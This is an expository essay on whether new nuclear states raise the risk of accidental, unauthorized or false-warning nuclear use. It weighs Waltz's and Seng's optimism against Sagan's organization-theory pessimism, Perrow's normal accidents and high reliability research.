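# Accidental nuclear use by new nuclear states: the dispute between proliferation optimists and organizational pessimists

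## What accidental nuclear use is, and how the dispute began

Accidental nuclear use is the explosion or firing of a nuclear weapon because of a technical fault, an unauthorized act, or a mistaken belief that an attack has begun. As far as anyone outside the nuclear governments can tell, it has never happened. Since 1981, political scientists have disagreed about whether it becomes more likely as more states acquire nuclear weapons.

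Two Americans, Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, set the terms of the dispute. Waltz, a theorist of international relations, expected new nuclear states (those in their first years with nuclear weapons) to keep their weapons safe because they have every reason to. Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, expected failures even under leaders who badly want to avoid them, because of the way large military organizations behave. Those who share Waltz's view are called proliferation optimists. They think that the slow spread of nuclear weapons makes war less likely and that the owners will keep the weapons under control. Their opponents are called proliferation pessimists, or organizational pessimists if, like Sagan, they reason from how organizations work.

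### Three kinds of failure

An accidental detonation is a nuclear explosion that nobody intended. Fire, a crash, careless handling or an electrical fault could cause one. If a lorry carrying a bomb crashed and burned, for example, the heat could set off the conventional explosive around the bomb's uranium or plutonium core unevenly. In a well-designed weapon, the uneven blast would scatter the core and contaminate the surrounding area without causing a nuclear explosion. In a crude weapon, it might squeeze the core enough to start a chain reaction.

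Unauthorized use means that someone fires or detonates a weapon without a valid order from the people entitled to give one. Suppose a colonel in charge of a missile battery loses contact with the capital during a war, decides that the government is dead, and fires at the enemy's largest city. This is unauthorized use even though nothing has malfunctioned.

Use on false warning is a deliberate launch by people who wrongly believe that an attack has begun. For example, radar operators might report six incoming missiles because of a software error, and the president, with about eight minutes to decide, might order a launch. Her order would be valid, the crews would obey it, and the weapons would work as designed.

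An argument that settles one of these cases often doesn't settle the others. A safer explosive might have saved the valley, but it would not have stopped the colonel. A lock whose code was kept in the capital would have stopped him, but not the president, who would have released the code. Motives also differ between the cases. Every government has a plain interest in preventing the lorry fire. The president also acts on her interest in survival, but she has wrong information, and the more she fears losing her weapons in the first minutes of an attack, the stronger her reason to fire. The argument that "states have every incentive to be careful" is therefore stronger for accidents like the lorry fire than for false radar warnings.

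One failure can also set off another. In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan describes how the American air force kept a bomber armed with thermonuclear weapons circling over an early-warning radar base at Thule, Greenland. If the radar links went dead, the crew could report whether a Soviet attack had begun. According to Sagan, nobody at headquarters had imagined that the bomber might crash and its bombs explode, which would have seemed to confirm such an attack.

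### Always and never

A government could rule out almost all of this by keeping its weapons in pieces in a vault, but it also wants them to work. Sagan credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this problem the always/never dilemma. Weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and never otherwise. In *The Limits of Safety*, his 1993 study of American nuclear accidents, Sagan describes what this meant for the military during the Cold War, in a passage that the blogger Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Political leaders wanted forces that could destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, even after a catastrophic nuclear attack on the United States. They also wanted no serious accidents, accidental detonations or unauthorized use. Sagan concluded that the commands had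 been "asked to do the impossible", and that they did better than anyone should have expected.

Specialists divide the measures in the same way, into positive control, which ensures that forces can use the weapons when ordered, and negative control, which prevents use without a valid order. A step that strengthens one can weaken the other. If a state stores its warheads apart from its missiles, an officer will find it harder to launch one without orders, and the state has hours to discover that a warning was false. But an enemy who finds the depots may be able to disarm the state within hours. If the state instead mounts the warheads on the missiles and disperses them, it becomes much harder to disarm, but junior officers then have custody of complete weapons on the roads.

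Some measures avoid this trade-off. An explosive that does not go off in a fire adds expense and weight and requires testing, but it does not delay a launch.

Much of the trade-off depends on who can fire. Assertive command keeps the ability to fire at the centre, while delegative command passes it to officers in the field. Delegation sometimes takes the form of predelegation, in which leaders authorize officers in advance to use weapons under stated conditions, such as the destruction of the capital. The distinction is not absolute, because leaders do not launch missiles themselves and every state that means to use its weapons must hand them over to crews at some point. Some states do this in peacetime, some do it as a crisis begins, and some would wait until fighting was well under way. A state can therefore look very safe in peacetime and much less safe in a crisis or war, when safety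 matters most.

### What a coded lock can prevent

The best-known device for negative control is the permissive action link, or PAL, a coded lock built into the weapon. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a PAL blocks arming unless two different correct codes are entered together or nearly so, so no single person can arm the weapon. The custodians usually change the codes on a regular schedule. The lock is meant mainly to stop insiders, whom Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* lists as people with legitimate access to the weapon and people at intermediate levels of the chain of command.

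American laboratories developed the locks around 1960, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The armed forces were wary, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, which is the always/never dilemma. The lock's backers changed its name because the original sounded too restrictive to officers.

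A PAL would have stopped the colonel as long as he did not have the codes. But leaders who fear that an enemy will destroy the capital first have a reason to send the codes to the field early, and the lock will not stop anyone who has them. Keeping the codes in the capital risks leaving the country with an arsenal that nobody can fire.

A PAL offers no real protection against the burning lorry, because it keeps out people without the codes but doesn't keep a damaged weapon from exploding. American designers handled accidents separately, by enclosing the parts that set off the weapon in an exclusion zone, which shuts out stray electrical energy. They controlled the way in with sturdy switches called strong links. They then added weak links, components that the weapon needs in order to work and that fail early in a fire or a crash. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, any accident severe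 enough to defeat the strong links will already have broken the weak ones, leaving the weapon unable to work.

A PAL also does not help with false warning, because the lock is designed to accept the codes of the president in the example. Knowing that a state has installed PALs therefore helps us assess only one of the three kinds of accidental use, and even then we also need to know the rules on who holds the codes.

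### The states in question

Ten states have built nuclear weapons. The first five were the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. "Later nuclear states" means the states that built them after these five.

| State | First test or presumed possession | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | |
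| France | 1960 | |
| China | 1964 | |
| Israel | about 1967 (presumed) | Has never declared its weapons |
| India | 1974 | Called the 1974 test peaceful; tested weapons in 1998 |
| South Africa | about 1980 (presumed) | Dismantled its weapons by the early 1990s |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Could probably build a weapon by the late 1980s |
| North Korea | 2006 | |

In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) count nine nuclear-armed states, which are all those in the table except South Africa. Russia and the United States hold almost 86 per cent of the warheads.

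Some governments conceal their nuclear weapons programs or do not acknowledge them. These opaque programs make it hard to say when a state's first years with nuclear weapons began, and even harder to learn what went wrong in them. In May 1998, as Sagan recounts in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, India tested five weapons and Pakistan claimed six tests, five to match India's and one to answer India's 1974 test. But Pakistan had probably been able to build a weapon for about a decade by then. Israel and South Africa never announced a test.

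Nuclear weapons have spread slowly. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) counted seven nuclear states, including India and Israel, and wrote that he would be surprised if the number doubled within the decade. He thought there would someday be "ten or twelve or eighteen". Forty-five years later there are nine. Waltz was right about the pace, and his optimism was always about gradual spread. The slow pace also leaves researchers very few cases for studying how new nuclear states behave.

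### What stable deterrence requires

Accidents entered the argument as part of a larger question, which is whether nuclear weapons keep the peace. Optimists hold that they do, through deterrence: a state will not attack if it expects devastating punishment in return. *More Will Be Worse* sets out three conditions that must hold for this to be stable between two states:

1. While one state has the weapons and its rival is still building them, the first must not start a preventive war.
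2. Both must have forces that can survive an attack and strike back.
3. Neither arsenal may be prone to accidental or unauthorized use.

Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, found that optimists and pessimists both use the criteria on this list but disagree about whether states will meet them. The dispute about accidental nuclear use concerns the last item, which is partly independent of the others. A reader could accept all of Waltz's arguments about preventive war and hidden missiles and still think that Sagan is right about accidents, because the fear of retaliation that restrains an attacker does not stop an accident such as a fire.

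False warning is hard to place in the list. In his 1981 paper, Waltz treats preventive war separately and makes false alarms a separate requirement: the survival of the force must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm. Knopf puts the danger under survivability, reasoning that a state whose weapons can survive an attack has no need to launch on a warning. Sagan discusses false warnings alongside accidents. Survivable forces remove the need to fire early, but they do not prevent false alarms or guarantee that frightened people with a few minutes to decide will wait. A state therefore cannot count on removing the danger by buying submarines or hiding missiles, which is a good reason to treat false warning as a form of accidental use, as Sagan does.

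### How the dispute began

Waltz published *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* in 1981 as Adelphi Paper 171, in a series from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. He was arguing against what he took to be the common view, that each additional nuclear state makes it more likely that someone will fire a weapon in anger or explode one by accident. He summed up that view as "More is therefore worse". Control of the weapons was one of many topics in the paper, and he addressed it while discussing the forces a small state needs for deterrence.

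According to Knopf, the first replies to the optimists said little about organizations. Critics argued that the calm between Washington and Moscow would not carry over to regions where rivals shared a border, differed in religion and had fought each other recently. Later pessimists went back to the Cold War and found accidents, near misses and dangerous practices that had attracted little notice. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is one of these later works, and it changed the argument by turning the supposedly reassuring American record into evidence for the pessimists' case.

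The pessimists still lacked a theory of their own, and Feaver complained at about this time that they mostly criticized Waltz's. Sagan tried to supply one in "The Perils of Proliferation", an article published in *International Security* in spring 1994. It drew on organization theory to predict that militaries would fail at all three requirements. A revised version became his chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate*, the book he and Waltz published together in 1995. The chapter's title, *More Will Be Worse*, is a reply to Waltz's subtitle and comes close to the phrase that Waltz had set out to refute.

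The book went through two more editions, which Sagan's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) dates to 2002 and 2012, though other writers often give 2003 and 2013. The second edition, *A Debate Renewed*, added material on India and Pakistan, terrorism and missile defence. The third, *An Enduring Debate*, added material on Iraq, Iran, North Korea and proposals to abolish nuclear weapons. Waltz died in 2013.

The historian Francis Gavin reviewed the third edition in 2012 and, according to the Wilson Center's *New Article by Senior Advisor Francis J. Gavin*, urged Waltz and Sagan to revisit their assumptions using newly opened archives. A 2009 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, *Kenneth Waltz*, called the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. This overstates what Waltz claimed. He wrote in 1981 that nobody could say the weapons would never be used, and he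 weighed that risk against the wars that deterrence prevents. One accident would not refute his argument, although a large enough one would make it very hard to defend. Knopf described the problem more precisely, arguing that a theory that predicts correctly in most cases may still be a bad basis for policy if the few cases it gets wrong are nuclear wars.

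## The optimists' case: new nuclear states have the motive and the means to keep weapons safe

Waltz gave only a few paragraphs of his 1981 paper to whether new nuclear states could control their weapons. His case on accidents builds on the argument he had already made about why leaders avoid war.

### Why leaders would take care

Waltz did not assume that rulers were wise or good at intricate calculation, only that they were "sensitive to costs", a phrase he took from the Israeli scholar Shai Feldman. He chose his examples from the rulers Western writers most feared. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped taunting Britain when it seemed British troops might come. Muammar Qaddafi's Libya traded commando attacks and air raids with Egypt in July 1977, but neither side let the fighting get out of control.

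Leaders also take more care as the stakes rise. Waltz thought that Britain and France stumbled into the Crimean War in the 1850s with little information because they expected an easy victory. Kennedy and Khrushchev, who faced a possible nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, were far more cautious.

Waltz then applied this reasoning to accidents. He argued that governments have "every incentive" to look after their weapons, because none wants to suffer retaliation for a warhead that hit another country by mistake. A government may even have to worry about weapons it did not fire. Waltz imagined a nuclear-armed Libya being blamed for someone else's anonymous attack and struck in retaliation.

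The threat of retaliation gives a state good reason to restrain a colonel who commands a missile battery. It gives the state little reason to prevent a lorry fire from setting off a bomb on its own road, because no other state would have cause to strike back. For a president whose radar shows six missiles, Waltz's remedy was a force that can survive an attack, so that she can wait before responding.

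### Ten weapons and ten dummies

A nuclear force survives an attack by hiding or moving, which usually means dispersing the weapons among more officers, further from the capital. Waltz thought Americans worried about this dispersal because they pictured arsenals the size of their own. He suggested that a small nuclear state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let other countries infer that it had more.

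Suppose that the enemy has found all twenty sites, ten with real weapons and ten with dummies, but can strike only fifteen and cannot tell which are which. If it picks its targets at random, it has about a 1.6 per cent chance of hitting all ten real weapons. Without the dummies, it could strike every weapon. The dummies need guards too, but they cannot explode in a fire or be used by an officer acting without orders. They give the state some of the protection of a larger arsenal without adding weapons it could lose control of.

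Even an attacker who could reach every site could not count on destroying every weapon. Waltz recalled that in 1962 the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. If a strike has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten weapons, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one survives.

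A government that trusts these odds does not need to keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, but it has to keep trusting them in a crisis. A leader who suspects that the enemy has learned which sites are real is in the same position as the president with eight minutes to decide.

### Who can build the weapons, and who would want to fire them

Waltz expected the difficulty of building a bomb to keep the least capable governments from acquiring one. A state needs highly trained scientists and engineers to produce nuclear weapons, and a state that bought them would have to hire technicians to maintain and control them. A weapons program also takes years of steady administration to produce results, and leaders who may soon lose power have more urgent problems. Soldiers who want political power prefer troops and aircraft, which are more useful in a coup.

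Waltz accepted that some states would fall into turmoil after building nuclear weapons, but he could not see what a faction fighting for power would gain by firing one, or whom it would aim at. He thought a faction was hardly more likely to fire one in a poor country than in a succession crisis in Moscow or Beijing. If one side in a civil war did fire at the other's stronghold, the result would be a national tragedy, but he judged this the use of nuclear weapons least likely to spread to other countries.

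This argument applies to people who might want to use a weapon, but a civil war can also break the chain of command when nobody wants to use one. If two rival presidents each claim authority over the missile force, the crews may not know whose orders are valid. Guards at a depot may desert, change sides or come under fire. These dangers remain even if Waltz was right that no contender would gain from a nuclear explosion.

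He also did not worry about governments with weak control over their generals. He did not think civilian control was secure in the Soviet Union either, and in China the military and civilian branches of government had fused. He thought soldiers might even be more cautious than civilians, because they dislike fighting under unfamiliar conditions and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like.

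### A claim about how new states compare with old ones

Waltz repeatedly compared the new nuclear states with the older ones. Every nuclear state, he wrote, goes through a period when its forces are crude, and all of them had so far managed to control those forces. The United States, the Soviet Union and China had done so when relations between them were at their most bitter. He asked why anyone should expect new nuclear states to have greater difficulties than the older ones had.

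Waltz therefore claims that new nuclear states should find it no harder to control their weapons than the old ones did, which is reassuring only if the old ones did well. The old nuclear states had a number of serious accidents, so a reader could agree with him that Pakistan would be as safe as the early United States and still find the risk alarming.

Even if new nuclear states were as careful as the older ones, each additional state would add to the total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that every nuclear state has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of accidental nuclear use. Over fifty years, five such states would have about a 22 per cent chance of at least one case between them, and ten would have about a 39 per cent chance. Waltz could accept such an increase if deterrence prevented enough wars in return. He needs that argument as well as the comparison with the older states to show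 that more nuclear states would be better.

### Seng on the advantages of small arsenals

Incentives explain why a government would try to keep its weapons safe, but not how a poor state would succeed without American locks, satellites and laboratories. Jordan Seng (1997) addressed that question in *Less Is More*, an article in *Security Studies*. He argued that minor nuclear states have advantages in command and control because their arsenals are small, and that these advantages can make up for much of what they lack in technology.

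The most obvious advantage of a small arsenal is that it needs fewer custodians. In 1981 Waltz put the American strategic arsenal at ten thousand warheads. If twenty people have access to each warhead, a state with that many must vet and watch 200,000 people, while a state with ten warheads must vet and watch 200. If one custodian in every 100,000 tries to misuse a weapon in a given year, the large state should expect two attempts a year and the small one should expect one every five hundred years. This assumes that custodians are equally reliable in both states, which organizational pessimists would dispute. But even if the small state's custodians were a hundred times less reliable, it would still see fewer attempts.

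A small force can also run on simpler procedures. A state with ten bombs in two depots does not have to coordinate bombers on airborne alert, submarines and bases on several continents, so it has fewer occasions for a crash or a misunderstood order. Simple rules can also provide some of the protection of a coded lock. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, a Nautilus Institute paper on nuclear command, control and communications, lists rules requiring several people to act together among the controls available to regional powers. The paper adds that even a coded lock only delays someone determined to get past it.

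With so few weapons, the leadership can also keep control in its own hands, an arrangement known as assertive command. It can do this without an elaborate system because the chain of command is short and the head of government can choose the handful of officers in it.

Seng's remaining point, about alert levels, helps the optimists' case the most. Knopf cites him for the claim that small arsenals are easy to move and hide. If hidden weapons are likely to survive an attack, the state can retaliate hours or days later, so it does not need to launch on warning or authorize officers in advance to launch. It can store its warheads apart from the missiles, or even in pieces. Waltz had already seen that such a force can deter. He wrote that Egypt could not know whether Israel had zero, ten or twenty warheads, or how many days Israel would need to assemble them.

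Low alert helps prevent all three kinds of accidental use. A bomb stored without its nuclear core cannot produce a nuclear explosion if the lorry carrying it burns. The colonel has no complete weapon to fire. The president can wait to see whether the six missiles are real. Seng's argument applies more broadly than Waltz's appeal to incentives, and it depends less on how careful the leaders are.

The benefits last only as long as the force stays small and the warheads stay in storage. Peter Feaver, whose reply to Seng appeared in the same issue, did not think a small arsenal solved the problem. A state that fears a surprise attack has reason to build more weapons and keep some ready, and each such step reduces the benefits Seng was counting on.

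### Karl on China, India and Pakistan

David Karl reached similar conclusions from the behaviour of particular states. In "Proliferation Pessimism and Emerging Nuclear Powers", published in *International Security* in the winter of 1996/97, he objected that pessimists projected the troubles of two superpowers onto countries with very different forces. The American and Soviet dangers arose in huge arsenals on high alert. China, India and Pakistan had not built such arsenals, so Karl saw little reason to expect the same failures there. His dissertation from about the same time, *Does nuclear proliferation really matter?* (Karl 1996), tested the competing theories on the Sino-Soviet and Indo-Pakistani rivalries, which he considered conspicuous but little studied.

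Sagan concedes much of this. At the end of *More Will Be Worse* he urges the United States and Russia to become more like some of the new nuclear states, with very small forces, weapon components stored away from the missiles and aircraft, and civilian organizations in charge of the warheads. That is close to the force Seng thought a minor nuclear state could manage.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg noted the concession in *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, his review of the joint book's second edition for The National Interest. Trachtenberg argued that if Sagan objects only to badly managed weapons, then Sagan has granted the heart of Waltz's case, because he accepts that a world of well-managed arsenals would be as stable as Waltz said. Trachtenberg himself did not believe it would be that stable, because of how crises unfold. *Rethinking Command and Control* (2015), a study of regional nuclear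 powers, states the conditional view more directly, attributing the danger to the posture a state adopts with its weapons, not to proliferation itself.

Trachtenberg's criticism is only partly fair. Sagan thinks small, separated forces are safer, but he doubts that military organizations will choose them or stick with them. He can therefore recommend such forces to every state and still predict that few will have them in twenty years. If Seng and Karl were right, a new nuclear state could be safer than the superpowers were, but whether it would be depends on its later decisions.

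In the 1990s, there was little evidence on that point. According to *Rethinking Command and Control*, Feaver had hardly any data when he first studied the command systems of regional powers in 1992, and the most recent nuclear test by such a state was India's in 1974. Karl and Seng wrote before the tests of 1998, when India and Pakistan still had opaque programs. A government that denies having nuclear weapons can't easily deploy them on mobile missiles. Some of the restraint Karl saw may therefore have been a by-product of secrecy, and it might not have lasted once the secrecy ended.

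### Is the fear of new nuclear states ethnocentric?

Optimists have also questioned the motives behind the fear of new nuclear states. Waltz complained that many Westerners seemed to regard third world people as "lesser breeds without the law", a line from Kipling, and that speculation was replacing evidence. He asked what Egyptian or Syrian government would risk several of its largest cities to destroy Israel. More than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities, and more than a quarter of Syria's in three.

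The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson developed the charge at greater length. In *Orientalism and the Arms Race* (1991), he examined how people in the West talk about countries that seek the same weapons the West already has. In *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* (2006), he found distrust of such countries among liberals as well as conservatives. Kenneth Adelman, a senior official under President Reagan, saw the real danger as "some miserable Third World country" that might use the weapons out of desperation or incivility. Hans Bethe, a physicist widely revered for his work on disarmament, thought that more responsible countries had to keep nuclear weapons to deter such states from using them. A talk published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation also cites a pamphlet from the Livermore weapons laboratory, which warned that smaller nations with deep grievances might lack the restraint of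 the two superpowers.

The charge seems right against Adelman, and against the pamphlet too, unless the pamphlet was based on evidence about restraint that it did not give. It works less well against Sagan, who deliberately took his main evidence from the United States. The American military is highly professional and under strong civilian control, so he considered it a tough test for his theory. He reasoned that if organizations failed to keep nuclear weapons safe there, they would probably fail more often elsewhere. In his later article on South Asia, Sagan also says that pessimists need not think Indian or Pakistani statesmen irrational or their governments weak.

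The American evidence can show that organizations fail in general, but to argue that new nuclear states will fail *more*, Sagan needs claims about the states themselves. He makes several in *More Will Be Worse*. Many likely nuclear states, he writes, have military governments, or civilian governments too weak to overrule their officers. Some have armies focused on domestic politics, and rulers who fear a coup may promote officers for loyalty ahead of competence. These claims are about institutions, and would apply equally to a European state with the same ones. They can and need to be checked country by country, and simply assuming them for every poor country is what Waltz and Gusterson complained of.

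The charge also supports less than optimists sometimes want it to. Showing that Westerners underrate Pakistani officers doesn't show that a Pakistani warhead would be safe in a fire. If people everywhere are much alike, we should expect the Pakistani air force to make the kinds of mistakes the American air force made. That supports Waltz's comparative claim but doesn't show that the absolute level of danger is any lower.

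### Waltz's replies to Sagan on accidents

Sagan's history of American near misses cast doubt on the claim that the older nuclear states had coped. In his reply in their joint book, Waltz argued that fear of accidents helps prevent them. His example was the Cuban missile crisis, when things went wrong that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had planned. He thought the fear of losing control had pushed both leaders to end the crisis quickly.

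This is a reasonable account of how two leaders behaved once they were frightened, and it explains why a crisis might end before an accident led to war. It explains less about accidents in normal times, when leaders are not frightened, or about a design fault that they do not fear because no one has noticed it.

Waltz also argued that the consequences would be limited if a weapon did go off. In 1981 he wrote that if weak states used nuclear weapons, "the world will not end", and that the superpowers were unlikely to be drawn in. According to The National Interest's review of the joint book, he expected a few nuclear explosions to sober the leaders on all sides and bring rapid de-escalation. Trachtenberg thought it just as likely that the country hit would retaliate in kind. After an accidental strike, the response would depend largely on whether the victim believed it was an accident. A government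 that had just lost a city would have little time to investigate, and its rival would call the strike an accident whether or not it was one.

Waltz never came to see the small new nuclear states as the main problem. Arms Control Wonk lists among his claims that the greatest international dangers come from the strongest states. Years later, in *Waltz Responds*, part of a magazine exchange about disarmament, he still pointed out how few countries had wanted nuclear weapons. The number of nuclear states had peaked at ten, when some of the Soviet Union's successors became independent with nuclear weapons on their soil, then dropped to seven before Pakistan and North Korea brought it up to nine. He thought most countries already felt secure enough without nuclear weapons.

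### From wanting safety to achieving it

Almost nobody in this dispute denies that new nuclear states want to avoid accidents. According to Knopf, the pessimists accept these good intentions but expect what happens to differ from what states intend. Sagan says the optimists believe that new nuclear powers will meet the requirements of deterrence because doing so is obviously in their interest, which he calls "a very problematic belief". Michael Krepon joked in an Arms Control Wonk post that Waltz assumed constant rationality and the absence of Murphy's Law.

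Waltz gave two reasons why states that want to keep their weapons safe would manage to do so. He said that the task is easy for a small force, and that any state able to build the weapons has people able to look after them. Seng's article makes the first claim much more plausible. The second is weaker, because designing a bomb that explodes is a different job from designing one that won't explode by accident, and a team under pressure to finish may put off the safety work. Also, the government as a whole wants safety, but the work falls to engineers with a deadline, officers whose promotion depends on readiness, and guards at the end of a long shift.

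Iraq's unfinished program is a difficult case for the claim that trained experts will keep weapons safe. Its weapon designers had the training that Waltz found reassuring, and they presumably wanted to avoid an accident. Yet United Nations inspectors found in the early 1990s that their bomb design would have been "highly unstable", and The National Interest's review recounts that the bomb might have gone off if it fell from the edge of a desk. Iraq never completed the weapon, so the designers may have meant to fix the fault later. The government had every incentive to make sure they did, but someone would first have had to tell it about the fault.

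## The pessimists' case: organizations fail even when leaders want safety

A government can act on its interest in safety only if it knows what its engineers and soldiers are doing and they carry out its orders as intended. Sagan expects large organizations to fall short on both, even when nobody in them is stupid or reckless. *More Will Be Worse* describes leaders who intend to behave rationally, but whose organizations influence what they believe, which options they hear about and how their decisions are carried out.

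Sagan distinguished this argument from the psychological criticism of deterrence, which held that some leaders lack the intelligence or emotional stability to make it work. If he is right, replacing a rash president with a calm one helps less than we might hope, because the air force stays the same.

### Routines and rival aims

Organization theorists use the term bounded rationality for the limits on what people in a large organization can calculate and coordinate. Nobody can weigh every option, so people follow standard procedures, settle for the first option that is good enough, and look for trouble where they have been trained to look or have found it before. They also tend to focus on the number meant to measure a goal and neglect the goal itself. A base commander with orders to keep nine in ten bombers ready to fly may care more about that figure than about how tired the mechanics are.

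The Egyptian air force had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel in June 1967. Its officers thought an Israeli attack would most likely come at dawn, so they flew patrols every morning from dawn until 7:30. The Israelis noticed and attacked at 7:45, when the aircraft had landed to refuel and the pilots were at breakfast. They virtually destroyed the force within hours. The routine was a sensible defense against the attack Egypt expected, but its regularity let Israel predict when the force would be vulnerable.

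Different parts of an organization also have conflicting goals. Sagan quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow on the quarrels between sales and production departments in every firm, and between doctors, nurses and administrators in hospitals. In the early 1950s, the leaders of the US Navy were reluctant to put ballistic missiles on submarines, although strategists now consider submarine-based missiles the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy. The admirals feared the missiles would take money from traditional ships, and even submariners thought submarines were for sinking ships. The missile's supporters in the navy eventually had to seek the backing of a civilian committee.

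Waltz argues that a state whose nuclear force can survive an attack need not act on a false warning. But Sagan expects officers to put off building such a force, because shelters and camouflage use up money they would rather spend on missiles and aircraft. China tested its first bomb in 1964 but, by his account, had no secure retaliatory force until the early 1980s. He grants that technical problems and the Cultural Revolution contributed to the delay. Yet China got through those years without copying the superpowers' large, alert forces, so a vulnerable state does not always prepare to fire early.

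### Normal accidents

Perrow studied how small failures combine into a large one. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) opens with the example of a man who misses a job interview, which Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* retells. The man's coffee pot cracks, and in the rush to make up time he locks his car keys inside. He has lent the spare key to a friend, his neighbour's car has a dead generator, and the bus drivers are on strike.

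Each failure was trivial, and each time he had something to fall back on. Perrow blamed the missed interview on the way the parts of the morning were connected, not on any single failure. He thought two features of a system make such accidents likely.

Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that its operators cannot readily follow. The coffee pot and the lent key were unrelated until that morning. Tight coupling means that the steps must happen in a fixed order and on time, with little slack. The man could have called a locksmith if the interviewer had been free all day.

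Perrow's theory applies only to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex, but there is usually time to fix what goes wrong. An assembly line is tightly coupled, but the workers can see what has jammed. A nuclear power station has both features, so its operators may have only minutes to respond to a combination of faults they have never seen. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

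Perrow called an accident "normal" if we should expect it sooner or later, even if it is rare. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for people who work on patient safety, reports his conclusion that in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, a major accident becomes more probable over time, whatever steps people take to increase safety.

Sagan thinks large nuclear arsenals meet both conditions. They are necessarily complex, and they are tightly coupled because their designers want them to retaliate promptly. The theory fits false warning best, since a faulty radar, an unannounced exercise and a nervous government could combine in a few minutes. It is less useful for the burning lorry, where a single part fails in a simple way.

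### How safety measures can backfire

Sagan adds a third condition to Perrow's two, which he lists in *Limits of safety*, the abstract of a conference talk. The people in an organization have narrow interests of their own, and these limit what it learns from accidents. Sagan also objects to each of the measures that an organization usually takes when it wants to be safe: installing backups, learning from its mistakes and building a strong culture of discipline.

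Backups work best when they fail independently. Suppose a safety switch fails once in every thousand times it is needed. Two such switches, failing independently, would both fail once in a million times. But if one in every hundred failures of the first switch has a cause that also disables the second, such as a fire or a careless technician, both will fail about eleven times in a million. The second switch is still well worth having, but an engineer who trusts the one-in-a-million figure underestimates the chance that both will fail by a factor of eleven, and may take risks because of it.

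A backup can also create a new danger, as the nuclear-armed bomber over the Thule radar base did. Sagan thinks organizations add such backups partly for political reasons. After an accident, leaders need to look as if they are doing something, and a new system brings some unit more staff, money and independence. The air force sent the bomber to Thule partly because it wanted a source of warning under its own control, although the base already had sensors to report an attack.

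Sagan later applied the argument to security guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. But each new guard is also another person who could help a thief or a saboteur. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn agreed that extra guards could do harm, and cited interviews suggesting that new security measures had made some guards feel less valued. But he pointed out that Sagan had shown only that the number of guards needs careful thought, as Sagan himself acknowledged. More guards might still make a plant much more secure. Similarly, Sagan's argument about nuclear weapons shows that a backup can cause an accident, but not that backups cause more accidents than they prevent.

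His argument about blame is harder to answer. After an accident, senior officers have good reason to fault someone junior, because it clears them of responsibility and firing an operator is usually easier than changing a dangerous procedure. Operators know this, so they keep quiet when they can. A technician who finds that he left a safety pin out of a warhead overnight can put it back and say nothing, or he can report it and risk his career. If he says nothing, his commander sees a clean record and the next technician may make the same mistake. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at an American missile base gave themselves the means to launch without authorization, and someone altered the evidence before investigators could discover what they had done.

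A government terrified of a nuclear accident may punish anyone who comes close to causing one. The harsher the punishment, the fewer near misses people will report, and the safer the government will think it is. This undercuts Waltz's reliance on incentives.

A strong culture can have the same effect. Sagan argues that the discipline and pride that make people follow the rules can also make them protect the organization's reputation and dismiss outsiders and internal critics. In the mid-1950s, civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that the US air force planned to send its nuclear bombers in a crisis to overseas bases where a surprise attack could destroy them. Officers of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, resisted the finding because they feared interference, embarrassment in front of Congress and damage to morale. The plans changed only after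 the analysts bypassed these officers and went to the leaders of the air force. The fault might have lasted much longer in a country without independent analysts, or one where they could not see the war plans.

### Organizations that rarely fail

Some organizations do dangerous work every day with very few accidents. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began to study them at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. They looked at air traffic control, an electricity grid and the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers, and their work became known as high reliability theory.

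Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, found that aircraft carriers performed very well in conditions that seem ideal for a normal accident. Aircraft land on a short, moving runway among fuel and live bombs, and the young crew turns over almost completely every forty months or so. The researchers attributed the ships' performance partly to constant training, with nearly everyone on board learning one job while teaching another. Newcomers questioned old habits, and long-serving petty officers defended the ones that worked.

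They also found a rule that bears on Sagan's argument about blame. The most junior sailor on the flight deck must stop operations if he sees a danger, without asking permission. His superiors may criticize his judgment, but they will not punish him for being wrong, and if he is right they often congratulate him in public. Blame therefore need not silence the people closest to the work, even in a strict military hierarchy. High reliability theorists accept that individuals make mistakes, but they believe that well-designed organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties", as Sagan fairly puts it in a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations*.

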